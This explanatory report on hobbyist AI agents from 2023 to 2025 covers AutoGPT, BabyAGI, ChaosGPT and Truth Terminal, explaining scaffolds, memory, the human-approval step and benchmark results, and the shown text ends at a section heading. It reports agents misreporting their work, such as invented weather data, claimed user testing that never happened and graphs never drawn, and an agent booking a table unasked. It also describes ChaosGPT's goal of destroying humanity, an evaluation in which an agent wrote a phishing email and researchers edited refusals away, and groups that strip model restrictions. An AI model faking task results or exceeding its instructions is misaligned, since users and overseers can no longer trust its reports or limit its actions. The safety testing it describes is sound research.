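# Autonomous AI agents built by hobbyists, from AutoGPT and ChaosGPT to Truth Terminal

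## What is a language-model agent, and who was building them at home?

An AI agent is a computer program that takes actions toward a goal without a person directing each one. Engineers have built software agents for decades. The agents in this history use language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next and can therefore write, answer questions and plan in words. In March 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a language model called GPT-4. Within weeks, people working alone had written short programs and posted them online for anyone to copy. These programs let GPT-4 set its own tasks and, in some versions, search the web and save files. The best known were AutoGPT and BabyAGI. An anonymous user soon gave AutoGPT the goal of destroying humanity and named the result ChaosGPT. In 2024 a New Zealander's social media bot, Truth Terminal,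 became famous for holding more than a million dollars' worth of cryptocurrency, at least on paper.

None of the builders whose names are known worked at an AI laboratory, which is why the episodes matter to arguments about AI risk. Observers disagreed sharply about what these people's agents could do and what that implied about individuals and dangerous AI. Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, reported that Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, thought the most immediate risk was an accidental bill from OpenAI but found it easy to imagine such agents becoming hard to control. A later profile of Truth Terminal's maker in Pirate Wires, an online magazine, presented his case as proof that "locking down AI is a fantasy". Choosing between these readings depends on how much of each result came from the software, how much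 from the person running it, and how much from a model that a large company had made.

### How text becomes action

A language-model agent is a language model connected to software that carries out the actions it chooses and returns the results to it. On its own, a language model only produces text. If someone asks it for tomorrow's first train to London, it may write a plausible time, but it can't look at a timetable. The software around the model, called the scaffold, is ordinary code that supplies its prompts, memory and tools and runs it in a loop.

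Suppose a user wants to find the first train from Edinburgh to London after eight tomorrow morning and save its time in a file. The scaffold sends the model a prompt, the text it has to respond to. The prompt contains the goal, a short list of commands (search the web, open a page, write a file, finish) and an instruction to reply with exactly one of them. The model replies with a line such as `search: trains Edinburgh to London tomorrow morning`. This line is only text and does nothing by itself. The scaffold checks it for a command it recognises, finds "search", and runs a web search. It then pastes the results below the original prompt and sends everything back to the model, which replies `open: result 1`. The scaffold fetches that page and adds its contents to the prompt. The model replies `write file: train.txt, 08:30`, the scaffold creates the file and adds a line confirming it, and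 the model replies `finish`.

In this cycle, called the agent loop, the model picks an action, the scaffold executes it, and the result goes into the next prompt. In the train example, the model wrote four short lines, and conventional code did the rest.

Much of the later history follows from this arrangement. The agent in the example could not have bought a ticket because its scaffold had no command for buying one. Adding that command would have changed what the agent could do without changing the model. The programmer can also make the scaffold wait for a person's approval before each action. Mistakes can carry over from one step to the next. If the model misreads an arrival time as a departure time, the wrong time goes into the next prompt, where the model is likely to treat it as fact.

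An agent's model keeps no memory from one reply to the next, so the scaffold has to resend the record of the task on every cycle. That record must fit into the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once. When it no longer fits, the scaffold has to condense or cut it, and the agent may then repeat a search it made ten minutes earlier.

Some of the famous programs were agents only in a loose sense. Nakajima's original BabyAGI produced tasks and written answers to them but, Kahn reported, did not execute its responses. Other developers made the versions that acted on the internet. Truth Terminal's posts went through its maker before they reached the public.

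### Rented models and downloaded ones

None of the hobbyists in this report built a language model from scratch. Those working in 2023 paid to use a company's model through an API, which lets a program send text to the model and receive its output. AutoGPT ran on the user's own computer and sent its prompts to GPT-4 on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI charged at least three cents per thousand tokens of input and six cents per thousand tokens of output. A token is a fragment of text, and a thousand tokens make about 750 words. At those rates, a 3,000-word prompt cost about 12 cents, not counting the output, and an agent sends a new prompt at every step of its loop. OpenAI could also refuse a request or close a user's account.

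The alternative is an open-weight model, whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine its output) anyone can download, run and alter. Nathan Benaich, an investor in AI companies, told Kahn in April 2023 that most of the new agents relied on costly calls to OpenAI, but that free models as capable as GPT-4 might support them in the future. *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent* (Lazar, 2024) reports that Ayrey's Truth Terminal used a version of Llama 70B, an open-weight model from Meta with about 70 billion parameters.

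Ayrey fine-tuned Llama, which means he trained the existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of text. Large companies use the same technique to make their chatbots helpful. In an example from Pirate Wires, if someone asks a model fresh from its first training for help with homework, it might simply continue with "I have to get it done tonight". Further training teaches it to respond as an assistant would. Ayrey's text trained the model toward something different, since it consisted largely of his own conversations with Claude Opus, a model from Anthropic. He told Agnew in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons* that the amount was perhaps 500 megabytes, which is tiny compared with what a large company uses to train a model in the first place.

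Understanding his bot's fortune requires some cryptocurrency terms. A token is a tradable unit of digital value whose owner is recorded on a public ledger shared by many computers. A private key is a secret code that lets anyone who has it spend the tokens at a particular address on that ledger. A wallet is a program or device that stores private keys, so a person can control the money in a wallet that carries a bot's name. A memecoin is a token with no product or income behind it, whose price depends on the attention it gets.

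### The builders

"Amateur" can mean unpaid, untrained or outside the profession, and the builders differ in which of these applies to them.

Toran Bruce Richards, who created AutoGPT, had experience in software but was an outsider to AI research. He graduated in game development from Edinburgh Napier University in 2020, according to the speaker biography AI Engineer's *Toran Bruce Richards*, and his early projects included a gravity simulation and a virtual-reality game. He then ran a company, Significant Gravitas, that applied real-time simulation to work for ecological organisations and defence contractors. Kahn, drawing on Richards's LinkedIn page, also describes a firm that took techniques from video games into other industries, so the common description of it as a games studio seems slightly off. ETCentric's *Auto-GPT Generates Social Sizzle, Ushers in Era of AI Agents* dates the company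 to 2018, so Richards presumably founded it as a student.

Toran Bruce Richards gave AutoGPT away to widen access to powerful AI and keep corporations from monopolising it, according to OpenUK's *A Fireside Chat* (2024). The hobby project soon became a company, which raised $12 million in venture funding in October 2023. AutoGPT's website biography, *Toran Bruce Richards*, now lists him as chief executive.

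The word fits Yohei Nakajima better. He was a partner at Untapped Capital, a venture firm that invests in very young companies, and he told Kahn that he was primarily an investor rather than a software developer, and new to GitHub, the website where programmers share code. He had noticed a trend of people treating ChatGPT as a business partner, asking it for a company idea and a plan and then doing what it suggested. He recalled in a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *AI Agents, VC Insights on AI, and Building in Public*, that he wondered whether he could remove the person from the process, and gave himself a weekend to prototype "an autonomous startup founder". A friend who saw his post about the prototype named it BabyAGI, after "artificial general intelligence", the hypothetical AI that could match people at almost any mental task. Nakajima said he realised only then that the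 program would work better as a general agent for carrying out tasks.

Nakajima's announcement took the form of a research paper with an abstract. The copy reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, *Task-driven Autonomous Agent Utilizing GPT-4, Pinecone, and LangChain for Diverse Applications*, includes a note that GPT-4 wrote the article from the code. A year and a half later he was still building agents, as an amateur programmer with a professional interest in the subject. In Every's *Building AI That Builds Itself*, he called his coding an "incredibly fun hobby" that also helped his day job, and said he writes code where other investors write blog posts about what they learn.

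The maker of ChaosGPT has stayed anonymous, so it is impossible to tell whether that person was an amateur in any sense. ChaosGPT ran on AutoGPT, which already contained the scaffold, and each user supplied a name, a role and up to five goals for the agent. Someone who could install AutoGPT and pay for an OpenAI account could have set up something similar without writing their own agent.

Writers have described Andy Ayrey in different ways. The Information called him an artist and web designer in rural New Zealand whose AI experiments were a passion project. DL News, which covers cryptocurrency, called him a website design consultant, and the newsletter amistrongeryet called him a performance artist. *Truth Terminal* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024), a podcast by two venture capitalists, called him an "AI researcher". One of the two, Marc Andreessen, had given Ayrey's bot $50,000 in bitcoin.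 These descriptions are compatible, since Ayrey had a digital consultancy, Constellate, and ran his AI projects alongside it.

Ayrey was an amateur, but an account by Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, suggests that he lacked an institution more than expertise. Lazar traces Truth Terminal's origins to a group of independent, mostly anonymous researchers who specialise in getting commercial models to drop the restrictions their makers impose. He thought that no other research he had met in the previous 18 months revealed more about whether language models reason, think or understand. This is one admirer's opinion, and he also urged the group to share its methods openly so that others could separate real insights from catchy ones. Ayrey has since started his own research lab, Upward Spiral.

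### Timeline, 2023 to 2025

Several of the 2024 dates below follow the chronology in *Preaching the Goatse gospel*, which the cryptocurrency news outlet Blockworks compiled while the events were still happening.

- **28 March 2023:** Nakajima announces a "task-driven autonomous agent".
- **30 March 2023:** Richards uploads AutoGPT to GitHub.
- **3 April 2023:** Nakajima publishes a simplified version of his agent's code, BabyAGI.
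- **April 2023:** An anonymous user runs AutoGPT as ChaosGPT.
- **October 2023:** The company behind AutoGPT raises $12 million.
- **19 March 2024:** Ayrey launches Infinite Backrooms, a project in which two copies of Claude Opus talk to each other.
- **17 June 2024:** Truth Terminal gets an account on X, formerly Twitter.
- **9 July 2024:** Andreessen sends about $50,000 in bitcoin to the bot's wallet.
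- **10 October 2024:** An unknown person creates the memecoin GOAT, which Truth Terminal goes on to endorse.
- **20 October 2024:** The GOAT tokens in the bot's wallet pass $1 million at market price.
- **January 2025:** Ayrey sets up a foundation through which human custodians can enter into contracts for the bot.

Nakajima announced his agent first, but Richards released his code first, and the two seem to have worked independently. BabyAGI's code was a pared-down version of an agent from 28 March, two days before Richards's upload, according to a project description that a user copied to the note-sharing site Scrapbox. The code itself came out on 3 April, according to noze's *BabyAGI*. Some of these dates conflict with published accounts. Kahn treated AutoGPT as the first program of its type and BabyAGI as a popular variant of it.

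The start date of Truth Terminal's account is less certain. Pirate Wires reports that it started in July 2024 and that the bot was negotiating with Andreessen within a week. Blockworks gives 17 June. The Information reports that Ayrey released the bot in spring and Andreessen discovered it in summer, which fits the June date better. The date of the payment is better supported, since Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* also gives 9 July.

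A rumour that Truth Terminal had created the GOAT coin helped drive the early excitement about it. DL News, Lazar, Horowitz and Andreessen all attribute the coin to an unidentified person, even though Horowitz and Andreessen describe Truth Terminal as autonomous.

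## How did AutoGPT and BabyAGI work?

Both programs automated something people were already doing by hand. On 15 March 2023, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4, a designer named Jackson Greathouse Fall gave the model a budget of $100 and asked it to make as much money as possible without breaking the law. GPT-4 wrote the plans, and Fall carried them out and reported back. He called the experiment HustleGPT, and other people soon copied it, starting the trend that Nakajima set out to automate.

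AutoGPT seems to have started from a similar idea. One of the earliest changes to its files, *Adds explination of memory and further clarifies what the user will do*, contains a prompt for "Entrepreneur-GTP" (the misspelling is original), an AI that starts with $100 and has the sole goal of increasing its net worth. The matching sum suggests that Richards had HustleGPT in mind, but $100 is a round number and this could be a coincidence.

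The technique also had a research precedent in *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2022), which prompted a model to alternate between written reasoning and actions, such as looking something up in Wikipedia. The result of each action was added to the prompt before the next piece of reasoning, so the model could change its plan based on what it found. AutoGPT's loop has the same structure. BabyAGI's original loop had the reasoning but no actions, so it never took in outside information.

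### BabyAGI's three calls

By Nakajima's own count, the BabyAGI file had 140 lines, of which 105 were code and the rest comments or blanks. The user supplied an objective and a first task. waynejo, in *babyagi_scala*, translated the early script into another programming language, and that version starts with the objective "Solve world hunger" and the task "Develop a task list". The program then repeats a cycle in which it calls the model three times:

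1. **Execute.** The program takes the first task off the list and sends it to the model with the objective. Whatever text comes back counts as the result.
2. **Create.** The program sends the objective, the finished task, its result and the unfinished tasks. It asks for new tasks that don't overlap with the unfinished ones.
3. **Reorder.** The program sends the whole list and asks for it back as a numbered list in order of priority, with nothing removed.

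In pseudocode, with the storage step that the next part explains:

```
tasks = [first task]
repeat:
    task    = take the first item off tasks
    context = search the database for the 5 closest matches to the objective
    result  = MODEL(objective, context, task)          # execute
    save result in the database, under the task's name
    new     = MODEL(objective, task, result, tasks)    # create
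    tasks   = MODEL(objective, tasks + new)            # reorder
```

The execution agent, task creation agent and prioritisation agent named in the code are three prompts to the same model. Nothing in the loop checks whether a result is true or whether the objective has been met. The program stops working only when the task list is empty, and the task creation agent keeps adding to it. Nakajima warned users that leaving the script running could lead to high API usage.

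Accounts differ on which toolkit and model BabyAGI used. In IBM's explainer *What is BabyAGI?*, Belcic and Stryker describe the standard version as using LangChain, a toolkit for connecting language models to other software. The title of Nakajima's announcement also mentions LangChain, along with GPT-4. But the script that waynejo translated calls OpenAI directly and uses text-davinci-003, an older model than GPT-4. The most likely explanation is that the announcement described the fuller agent of 28 March, and later writers applied that description to the simplified code Nakajima released in April.

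### Memory as a list of numbers

BabyAGI kept its results in a vector database. After each task, the program sent the result to an embedding model, which converts text into a long list of numbers called a vector. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The model, OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, produced 1,536 numbers for each text, whatever its length. The program then saved the vector, the result and the name of the task in Pinecone, a commercial database built to search for similar vectors.

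A search of the database converts the query into a vector too, and then looks for the stored vectors closest to it. One way to measure closeness is the squared distance between two vectors *a* and *b*:

d(a, b) = (a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + … + (aₙ − bₙ)²

Suppose each vector had only two numbers, and the vector for the objective "write a weather report" was (0.9, 0.1). A stored result about temperatures, at (0.8, 0.2), would be at a squared distance of 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. A stored result about website costs, at (0.1, 0.9), would be at a squared distance of 0.64 + 0.64 = 1.28. The search would return the temperature result first, even if it had no words in common with the objective.

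A program could work around the small context windows of 2023 by storing far more than fitted in a prompt and fetching only the relevant parts. The early BabyAGI made almost no use of this method. In the version that waynejo translated, the program fetches the five closest matches but leaves them out of the prompt, so the search has no effect on the answer. Nakajima's own description of the execution prompt lists only an introduction, the objective and the task, so his script probably left the matches out too.

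LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide* rebuilt the program with LangChain's tools and did put the matches into the prompt. But it always searched for the overall objective rather than the current task, and the search returned the names of completed tasks without their results. The prompt could therefore show that an earlier step had checked the temperature, but not what the temperature was.

### A weather report with no weather

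The same guide includes a short run with the objective "Write a weather report for SF today", which its writers limited to three cycles.

| Cycle | Task | Model's answer | Tasks then on the list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Make a to-do list | Four steps, ending with publishing the report | 5 |
| 2 | Gather data on the expected temperature range | Low of 55°F, high of 68°F | 9 |
| 3 | Check current conditions | 65°F and clear, with a range of 60 to 70°F | Run ended |

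The program had no connection to a weather service, so the model made up the temperatures. It introduced the first set with "I have gathered data" because answers to such requests normally begin that way. LangChain acknowledged this in its guide, which describes BabyAGI as an agent that can "pretend to execute tasks". The temperature range in the third cycle contradicts the one in the second, probably because the prompt did not include the earlier figures.

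The list also grew faster than the program could work through it. After two completed tasks, it had gone from one item to nine, and writing the report was second from last. This happened because the program requested new tasks after every result, and a model usually generates some when prompted.

In another run of the same objective, in LangChain's JavaScript guide, the reordering call dropped several tasks about checking the forecast, despite an instruction in the prompt not to remove any. A few lines of code could have compared the lists before and after, but neither LangChain's Python version nor the early script as translated contains such a check.

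### What tools added

LangChain's *BabyAGI with Tools* lets BabyAGI act by replacing the first of its three calls, which executes tasks, with an agent. In the JavaScript guide, that agent has a web search tool and a prompt for writing to-do lists, and it runs on a ready-made template based on ReAct. Each task then starts a smaller loop, in which the model can search, read the results and search again before it answers. The calls that create and reorder tasks stay the same.

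The weather answers improved. The model now gave a different temperature for each of the next five days, and a wind forecast whose clipped phrasing looks like text from a real weather page. Other answers were as empty as before. One task was to create a graph of the past week's weather, but the agent had no drawing tool, and the model only described what such a graph would show. For the next graph, it wrote that the figures "can be seen in the graph created". The program treated both tasks as complete.

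It also looked up the average wind speed for the past month twice, getting 3.2 metres per second the first time and 2.7 the second. The prompt for creating tasks included an instruction to avoid overlap with *unfinished* tasks, so nothing prevented a finished one from returning to the list. Even with search, the program had no way to check whether the model had completed a task it claimed to have completed.

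### AutoGPT before it was a program

AutoGPT began with a person doing the scaffold's work by hand. Just before adding its first loop code, the project saved a log of a conversation with Entrepreneur-GTP (*Adds the 3rd message log file to the repository*). The prompt lists commands such as searching Google and registering accounts, but someone was evidently typing or pasting in the results. When the model used a command that didn't exist, the reply was "UNKNOWN COMMAND" once and "Unknown command:" another time, a difference that code would be unlikely to produce.

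The model first issued a search for simple and profitable online business ideas, which returned three results without web addresses. It then requested a summary of the top result, using an address it must have guessed. It still received a summary, and saved a list of ideas from it to long-term memory, which at this stage was a section at the end of the prompt.

Its next command was "Evaluate and select ideas", which wasn't on the list. After the error message, it issued a command to start a second copy of GPT-4 and have that copy choose the best idea "in the long-term memory", but didn't include the ideas in the request. The second copy answered "Blogging with affiliate marketing", which the model saved. It then tried to issue the entire business strategy as a single command and got another error. Next, it used another copy of GPT-4 to write a generic ten-step plan for a blog, beginning with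 "Choose a niche", but it had not yet created the blog.

The first loop code, *Adds beginings of autonomous loop using gtp-4 api*, only sent whatever the user typed to GPT-4, along with the prompt and the history, and printed the reply. An early follow-up added a placeholder function for each command. The search function returned the words "Executing Google Search with term" followed by the query, and the function for opening an account returned a similar sentence without opening anything. Working commands replaced the placeholders within weeks.

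### The prompt and the reply

AutoGPT's prompt combined a name, role and goals chosen by the user with a long fixed text. The full text in *AutoGPT's Prompt* (2023), saved on 19 April, still has the goals from the business experiment: increase net worth, grow a Twitter account, and develop and manage several businesses. By then, the project was already describing itself more broadly. An early description, quoted in the forum post *Auto-GPT open sourced disaster*, was of a program that manages businesses to increase net worth. A later version of the documentation described Auto-GPT, as the project then spelled its name, as pursuing "whatever goal you set".

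The fixed text began with constraints that required the model to make decisions without the user's help, use only the listed commands and, because its short-term memory held only about 4,000 words, save important information to files. The list of commands came next, followed by instructions to criticise its own behaviour constantly and to finish in as few steps as possible because "every command has a cost". The text ended with a template for the reply.

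The template was in JSON, a format with labelled fields that ordinary code can read reliably. For the train journey in the previous section, a reply might have looked like this:

```
{
  "thoughts": {
    "text": "I need tomorrow's train times.",
    "reasoning": "There is no timetable in my memory.",
    "plan": "- search for trains\n- save the first one after eight",
    "criticism": "I should check the date on the timetable.",
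    "speak": "I'll look up the trains."
  },
  "command": {
    "name": "google",
    "args": { "input": "trains Edinburgh to London tomorrow morning" }
  }
}
```

The program acted only on the command. It displayed the thoughts on the screen and could read the "speak" line aloud, which gave users the impression of watching it think. The thoughts could still affect the outcome, because a model writes its reply from beginning to end and each part influences what follows. In the earliest templates the command came before the thoughts, so the reasoning could only justify a choice the model had already written down. Later versions reversed the order, which brought AutoGPT closer to ReAct.

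### The commands

A copy of the code from spring 2023 offers the model about twenty commands.

| Purpose | What the model could ask for |
| --- | --- |
| Web | Search Google; open a page and answer a question about it |
| Files | Write, read, extend, delete or search for files |
| Code | Run a Python program; analyse or improve code; write tests; copy a code project from the internet |
| Helpers | Start, message, list or delete another agent |
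| Publishing | Post a tweet; generate an image |
| Control | Do nothing; declare the task complete |

AutoGPT left some commands out of the prompt unless the user had enabled them in the settings. These included commands for downloading files and for typing instructions directly into the operating system. The most open-ended standard command was running Python, which in principle let the agent do things for which AutoGPT had no command by writing and running its own programs. AutoGPT's documentation recommended using a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the real one, for tasks that needed high security.

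A helper agent was just a separate conversation with a model, usually the cheaper GPT-3.5, that returned text. It had access only to what the main agent put in its prompt, so the request in the early log to choose from ideas "in the long-term memory" was a poor one.

LangChain's *AutoGPT*, another rebuilt version, ran the weather task that BabyAGI had failed. Its agent, Tom, had commands to search, read files, write files and finish.

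In the first cycle, the model received the prompt and the goal. It reasoned that it had no current weather information in its memory and replied with a command to search for conditions in San Francisco. The scaffold ran the search and added the results to the history. In the second cycle, the model received those results and replied with a command to write `weather_report.txt`, with a temperature and chance of rain for four parts of the day (for example, 53° and a 1% chance of rain in the morning). The scaffold created the file. In the third cycle, the history included the model's earlier command and confirmation that it had worked, and the model replied with "finish".

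BabyAGI had made up two sets of temperatures and created a backlog in three cycles. AutoGPT could complete the job in three cycles because it could look up the weather, save the report and issue a command to stop. But this was a simple task that LangChain had picked for a tutorial, and here too the model alone decided that the work was done.

### What AutoGPT could remember

AutoGPT had several kinds of memory, including files on the user's disk. Its message history held everything from the current run, but only the latest part fitted into a prompt. For older material it used vectors, as BabyAGI did. After each action it saved the model's reply, the result and any comment from the user as one entry. It stored these entries in an ordinary file on the user's computer by default, but users could choose one of several databases instead, including Pinecone.

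*AutoGPT / autogpt /chat.py*, the file that put together each request to the model, shows how the program divided the limited space among these parts. The program set aside 1,000 tokens for the reply. It then added the fixed prompt, the date and up to ten old entries, found by matching them against the last nine messages. If this came to more than 2,500 tokens, it cut back the old entries until the total fitted. It filled the remaining space with recent messages, starting with the newest.

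A limit of 4,000 tokens, about what GPT-3.5 could handle at the time, could leave fewer than 500 tokens (roughly 375 words) for recent messages. A single long web result could fill that space, leaving earlier steps out of the prompt unless the memory search happened to retrieve them.

By default, Auto-GPT's "long-term" vector memory didn't last between runs. According to Auto-GPT's documentation, the program wiped this memory at every start unless the user had chosen a database called Redis and changed a setting.

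In the same file, which is a later copy of the code, AutoGPT's main loop uses whichever model the user assigned to a "fast" slot. The documentation lists both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as options for that slot. The first version of the loop called GPT-4 by name, and AutoGPT is commonly described as GPT-4 acting on its own. But some of the runs that people shared as demonstrations of GPT-4 may have depended mostly on the weaker GPT-3.5.

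### The approval step and continuous mode

By default, AutoGPT couldn't carry out a command until a person agreed to it. Its main loop, in simplified form, was:

```
repeat:
    reply   = MODEL(prompt, date, old entries, recent messages)
    command = read the command in reply
    if continuous mode is off and no approvals remain:
        show the command and wait for the user
    if the user quits: stop
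    if the user typed a comment: result = the comment
    else: result = run the command
    save reply, result and comment to memory
    add result to the message history
```

AutoGPT's code paused before each action, when the user could still prevent it, although the documentation describes the user as choosing what to do "after each action". Typing `y` approved one command. Typing `y -5` approved the next five, four of which the user hadn't yet seen, and `n` ended the program. Any other text cancelled the command and went to the model as feedback. Even when the user was approving every step, the prompt included the constraint "No user assistance", which instructed the model to work alone.

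Continuous mode removed the pause. A user turned it on by adding `--continuous` when starting the program. ChaosGPT's maker did this in April. Auto-GPT's documentation warned that the AI might "run forever or carry out actions you would not usually authorize". The user could still stop the program from the keyboard or set a maximum number of cycles in advance.

Continuous mode removed the user's chance to refuse an action, such as posting a tweet or deleting a file, but it added no commands and didn't change the model. Users who read each command before approving it could catch a bad one, but approving fifty at a time was already close to continuous mode.

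AutoGPT later moved away from letting a model choose every step. According to the project, users of the current platform build an agent by connecting blocks that each perform a single action. The 2023 program remains available as AutoGPT Classic.

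## What could AutoGPT and BabyAGI finish when people ran them?

Enthusiasts made big claims for both programs in the spring of 2023. On 1 April, two days after releasing AutoGPT, Richards posted that it could now write and run Python code, which allowed it to "recursively debug, develop and self-improve". Gizmodo Australia, which reproduced the post, also mentioned an agent that phoned a pizza place and ordered. Kahn wrote that BabyAGI could plan and run a campaign to gain Twitter followers, or create and operate a content marketing business. He described videos of people using it to look for sales leads, and said that several people had used such agents to write, test and debug software autonomously.

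Most of this evidence came from demonstrations, and the people who posted them chose which runs to show. A video can show that a program did something once, but not how many attempts failed first. A video of an agent collecting sales leads doesn't show that anyone bought anything. AutoGPT could run Python, which let it edit code, in principle including its own, but such edits wouldn't necessarily improve the code.

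In *On AutoGPT* that April, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz first wrote that AutoGPT had accomplished "absolutely nothing". He then softened this, because some people found it faster than ordinary GPT-4 for market research. But GPT-4 or Microsoft's Bing chatbot could already do most of the tasks he saw it complete, though the agent perhaps saved the user some prompting. He also noticed that few people were showing off finished work. A news report from the same month, *Hype grows over “autonomous” AI agents that loop GPT-4 outputs* (2023), similarly concluded that the programs did "not very much" yet and needed a lot of hand-holding.

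### What users got

Avram Piltch tried both programs for Tom's Hardware and published one of the most detailed accounts. His most successful AutoGPT run took about 45 minutes and dozens of steps to build the three-page website he wanted for a made-up web design company. The text was generic and partly false. The home page advertised a team of experienced developers that didn't exist. Piltch had specified that the company collects no user data, but the privacy policy said it might collect names, addresses and browsing behaviour.

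He then asked for a tutorial on the Windows 11 Start menu. AutoGPT wrote a draft and indicated that its next step would be to test it on a group of users. Piltch didn't know how it could do this, so he approved the step to find out. About ten seconds later, AutoGPT reported that it had refined the tutorial "based on the feedback received", but it had changed hardly a word. The finished tutorial put the Start button in the wrong place and confused the menu with a separate piece of software.

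BabyAGI was slightly more accurate than AutoGPT but worse at finishing tasks. Piltch asked it to choose and write five Windows tutorials. It listed five topics and wrote the first tutorial, then replaced the whole list and started again, sometimes with a topic it had already covered. He eventually stopped it manually. He found no practical task that either program did well, though he thought the idea was sound and expected better models to improve the results.

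Clayton O'Dell, a computer science student, had a much better experience. In *Why I Fired My AI Agent*, published in The New Atlantis, he describes asking AutoGPT for a highly rated restaurant in Lyon with a table for two the following Friday. When its Google searches turned up nothing suitable, it rewrote its code to use a different search engine and new queries, which O'Dell found "scary but incredible". He says it then booked a table, which he hadn't asked it to do. He mentions no confirmation from a restaurant, however, so the booking may have been made up, like Piltch's test readers.

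In August 2023, after the novelty had worn off, a user of the technology forum Hacker News asked whether anyone had got an agent to do useful work, and said their own attempts had mostly ended in loops, according to the summary in Best of AI's *Ask HN* (2023). User reports like this are good evidence of how the programs failed, but not of how often, because people are more likely to post about a ridiculous failure than a dull success.

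### Controlled tests

Three groups of researchers counted successes, but only one ran AutoGPT more or less as hobbyists did. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) has 466 questions that people find simple but tedious, each with one short answer that a program can mark. Level 1 questions need at most one tool and about five steps. One asks how many patients enrolled in a particular clinical trial on acne, according to a US government health website. Level 2 questions take roughly five to ten steps and several tools. Level 3 questions have no limit on steps or tools. One begins with a NASA photograph of two astronauts, one of whom looks smaller, and asks which member of that astronaut's group spent the least time in space, and for how many minutes.

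| Who answered | Level 1 (146 questions) | Level 2 (245 questions) | Level 3 (75 questions) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 alone | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% |
| AutoGPT with GPT-4 | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4 with plugins | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% |
| People | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% |

AutoGPT's percentages correspond to 21 correct answers on Level 1 and one on Level 2, or 22 out of 466. GPT-4 alone, with no tools and no loop, averaged about 20 correct answers. AutoGPT averaged 7.6 minutes per Level 1 question, compared with 6.8 minutes for a person and about 11 seconds for GPT-4 alone.

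In tests by Mialon and colleagues, AutoGPT beat plain GPT-4 by five points on Level 1 but fell behind on Level 2. Their discussion contradicts the Level 1 result, describing AutoGPT as disappointing compared with GPT-4 even there. They suspected its prompts or settings, but a long search may also have sometimes led the model away from an answer it would have given from memory. One co-author worked at AutoGPT, so a careless or hostile set-up seems unlikely.

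The plugins row is the most informative comparison. Plugins were add-ons that gave ChatGPT tools such as web browsing. The researchers picked the plugins for each question by hand and treated the result as an estimate of what GPT-4 could do with well-chosen tools. When a person made that choice, the same model scored twice as high as AutoGPT on Level 1 and far higher on Level 2. In 2023, then, much of AutoGPT's trouble came from choosing tools badly.

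*Eliza* (2025), a paper on a different agent framework, gives AutoGPT slightly different scores of 15.05%, 0.63% and 0%. These probably cover only the 300 questions whose answers Mialon and colleagues withheld for a public leaderboard. Agents have since improved greatly on this test. The best one listed in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) answered 64.8% of the 165 public questions.

Yang, Yue and He (2023), in *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making*, got better results from AutoGPT by giving it narrower tasks in two simulators. One was an online shop with more than a million products from Amazon, where the agent had to buy an item that matched a description in every detail, including options and price. The other was a text game about household chores, such as heating a mug and putting it on the countertop.

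| Model inside AutoGPT | Shopping (50 tasks) | Household (134 games) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 24% | 48.5% |
| Claude | 14% | 8.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 12% | 7.5% |
| Vicuna (open-weight) | 0% | 0% |

Vicuna failed every task in the shop because it couldn't produce replies in the format the scaffold required. These figures are consistent with a hobbyist's earlier report in *Adventures in AGI 1* (2023) that no other model worked as well as GPT-4 in either AutoGPT or BabyAGI.

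Yang and colleagues concluded that AutoGPT had potential for practical use, partly because with GPT-4 it beat small models trained specially for these tasks. Its lead was large in the household games (48.5% to 30.6%) but small in the shopping tasks (24% to 22.7%). When the researchers added the trained model's top five suggestions to each prompt, AutoGPT's shopping score rose to 32%.

The test scaffold differed from a hobbyist's in ways that should have helped. The agent had a short, fixed set of actions, such as searching and clicking on an item. Each came with one to three worked examples, because the agent did poorly without them. Runs were limited to 20 steps in the simulated shop and 35 in the games, so the agent couldn't loop indefinitely. Even so, AutoGPT with GPT-4 made a purchase in 34 of the 50 shopping tasks, and 22 of those purchases were wrong.

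AutoGPT may also have been hard to adapt. *AutoGen* (2023) reported difficulty getting it to follow the instructions for a set of browser tasks, but the paper came from the developers of a competing toolkit, who had an interest in that conclusion.

The hardest of the tests, reported in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), used four simple agents of the same general kind as AutoGPT, three built with versions of GPT-4 and one with Claude. The researchers built them at METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, to find out how close such agents were to surviving on their own by earning money, renting computers and copying themselves. Each agent attempted twelve tasks that the researchers considered easier than surviving this way.

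Of the 48 runs, nine succeeded and three partly succeeded. All four agents found a password in a file system. Two made a phone call through an online service, two looked up an election result on Wikipedia and one listed the most-read BBC articles. No agent completed any of the other eight tasks, which included creating a usable Bitcoin wallet, counting the dogs in a picture and setting up a language model on a rented server. One agent that failed the Wikipedia task didn't scroll far enough down the page and decided to wait until the election results were out.

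In the longest run the researchers describe, the agent took more than a hundred actions trying to obtain a Harvard student's password with a deceptive email. The student had agreed to take part, and the researchers intercepted the emails. The agent researched a different person with the same name and wrote a plausible invitation based on that person's interests. It then made an unconvincing copy of Harvard's login page from a written summary of the original, and finally got stuck clicking the wrong part of a web-hosting company's site.

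These agents had several advantages over AutoGPT. They could type commands straight into an operating system, which AutoGPT didn't allow by default, and three of the four had context windows of about 32,000 tokens or more. When a model refused a task as unethical, the researchers edited its reply so that the model would continue. Kinniment and colleagues thought the agents represented what someone could achieve with moderate effort and publicly known techniques. They judged it highly unlikely that casual users of the same models could come close to building an agent that could survive on its own, but warned that better scaffolds, fine-tuning or larger models could change this.

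### How the runs went wrong

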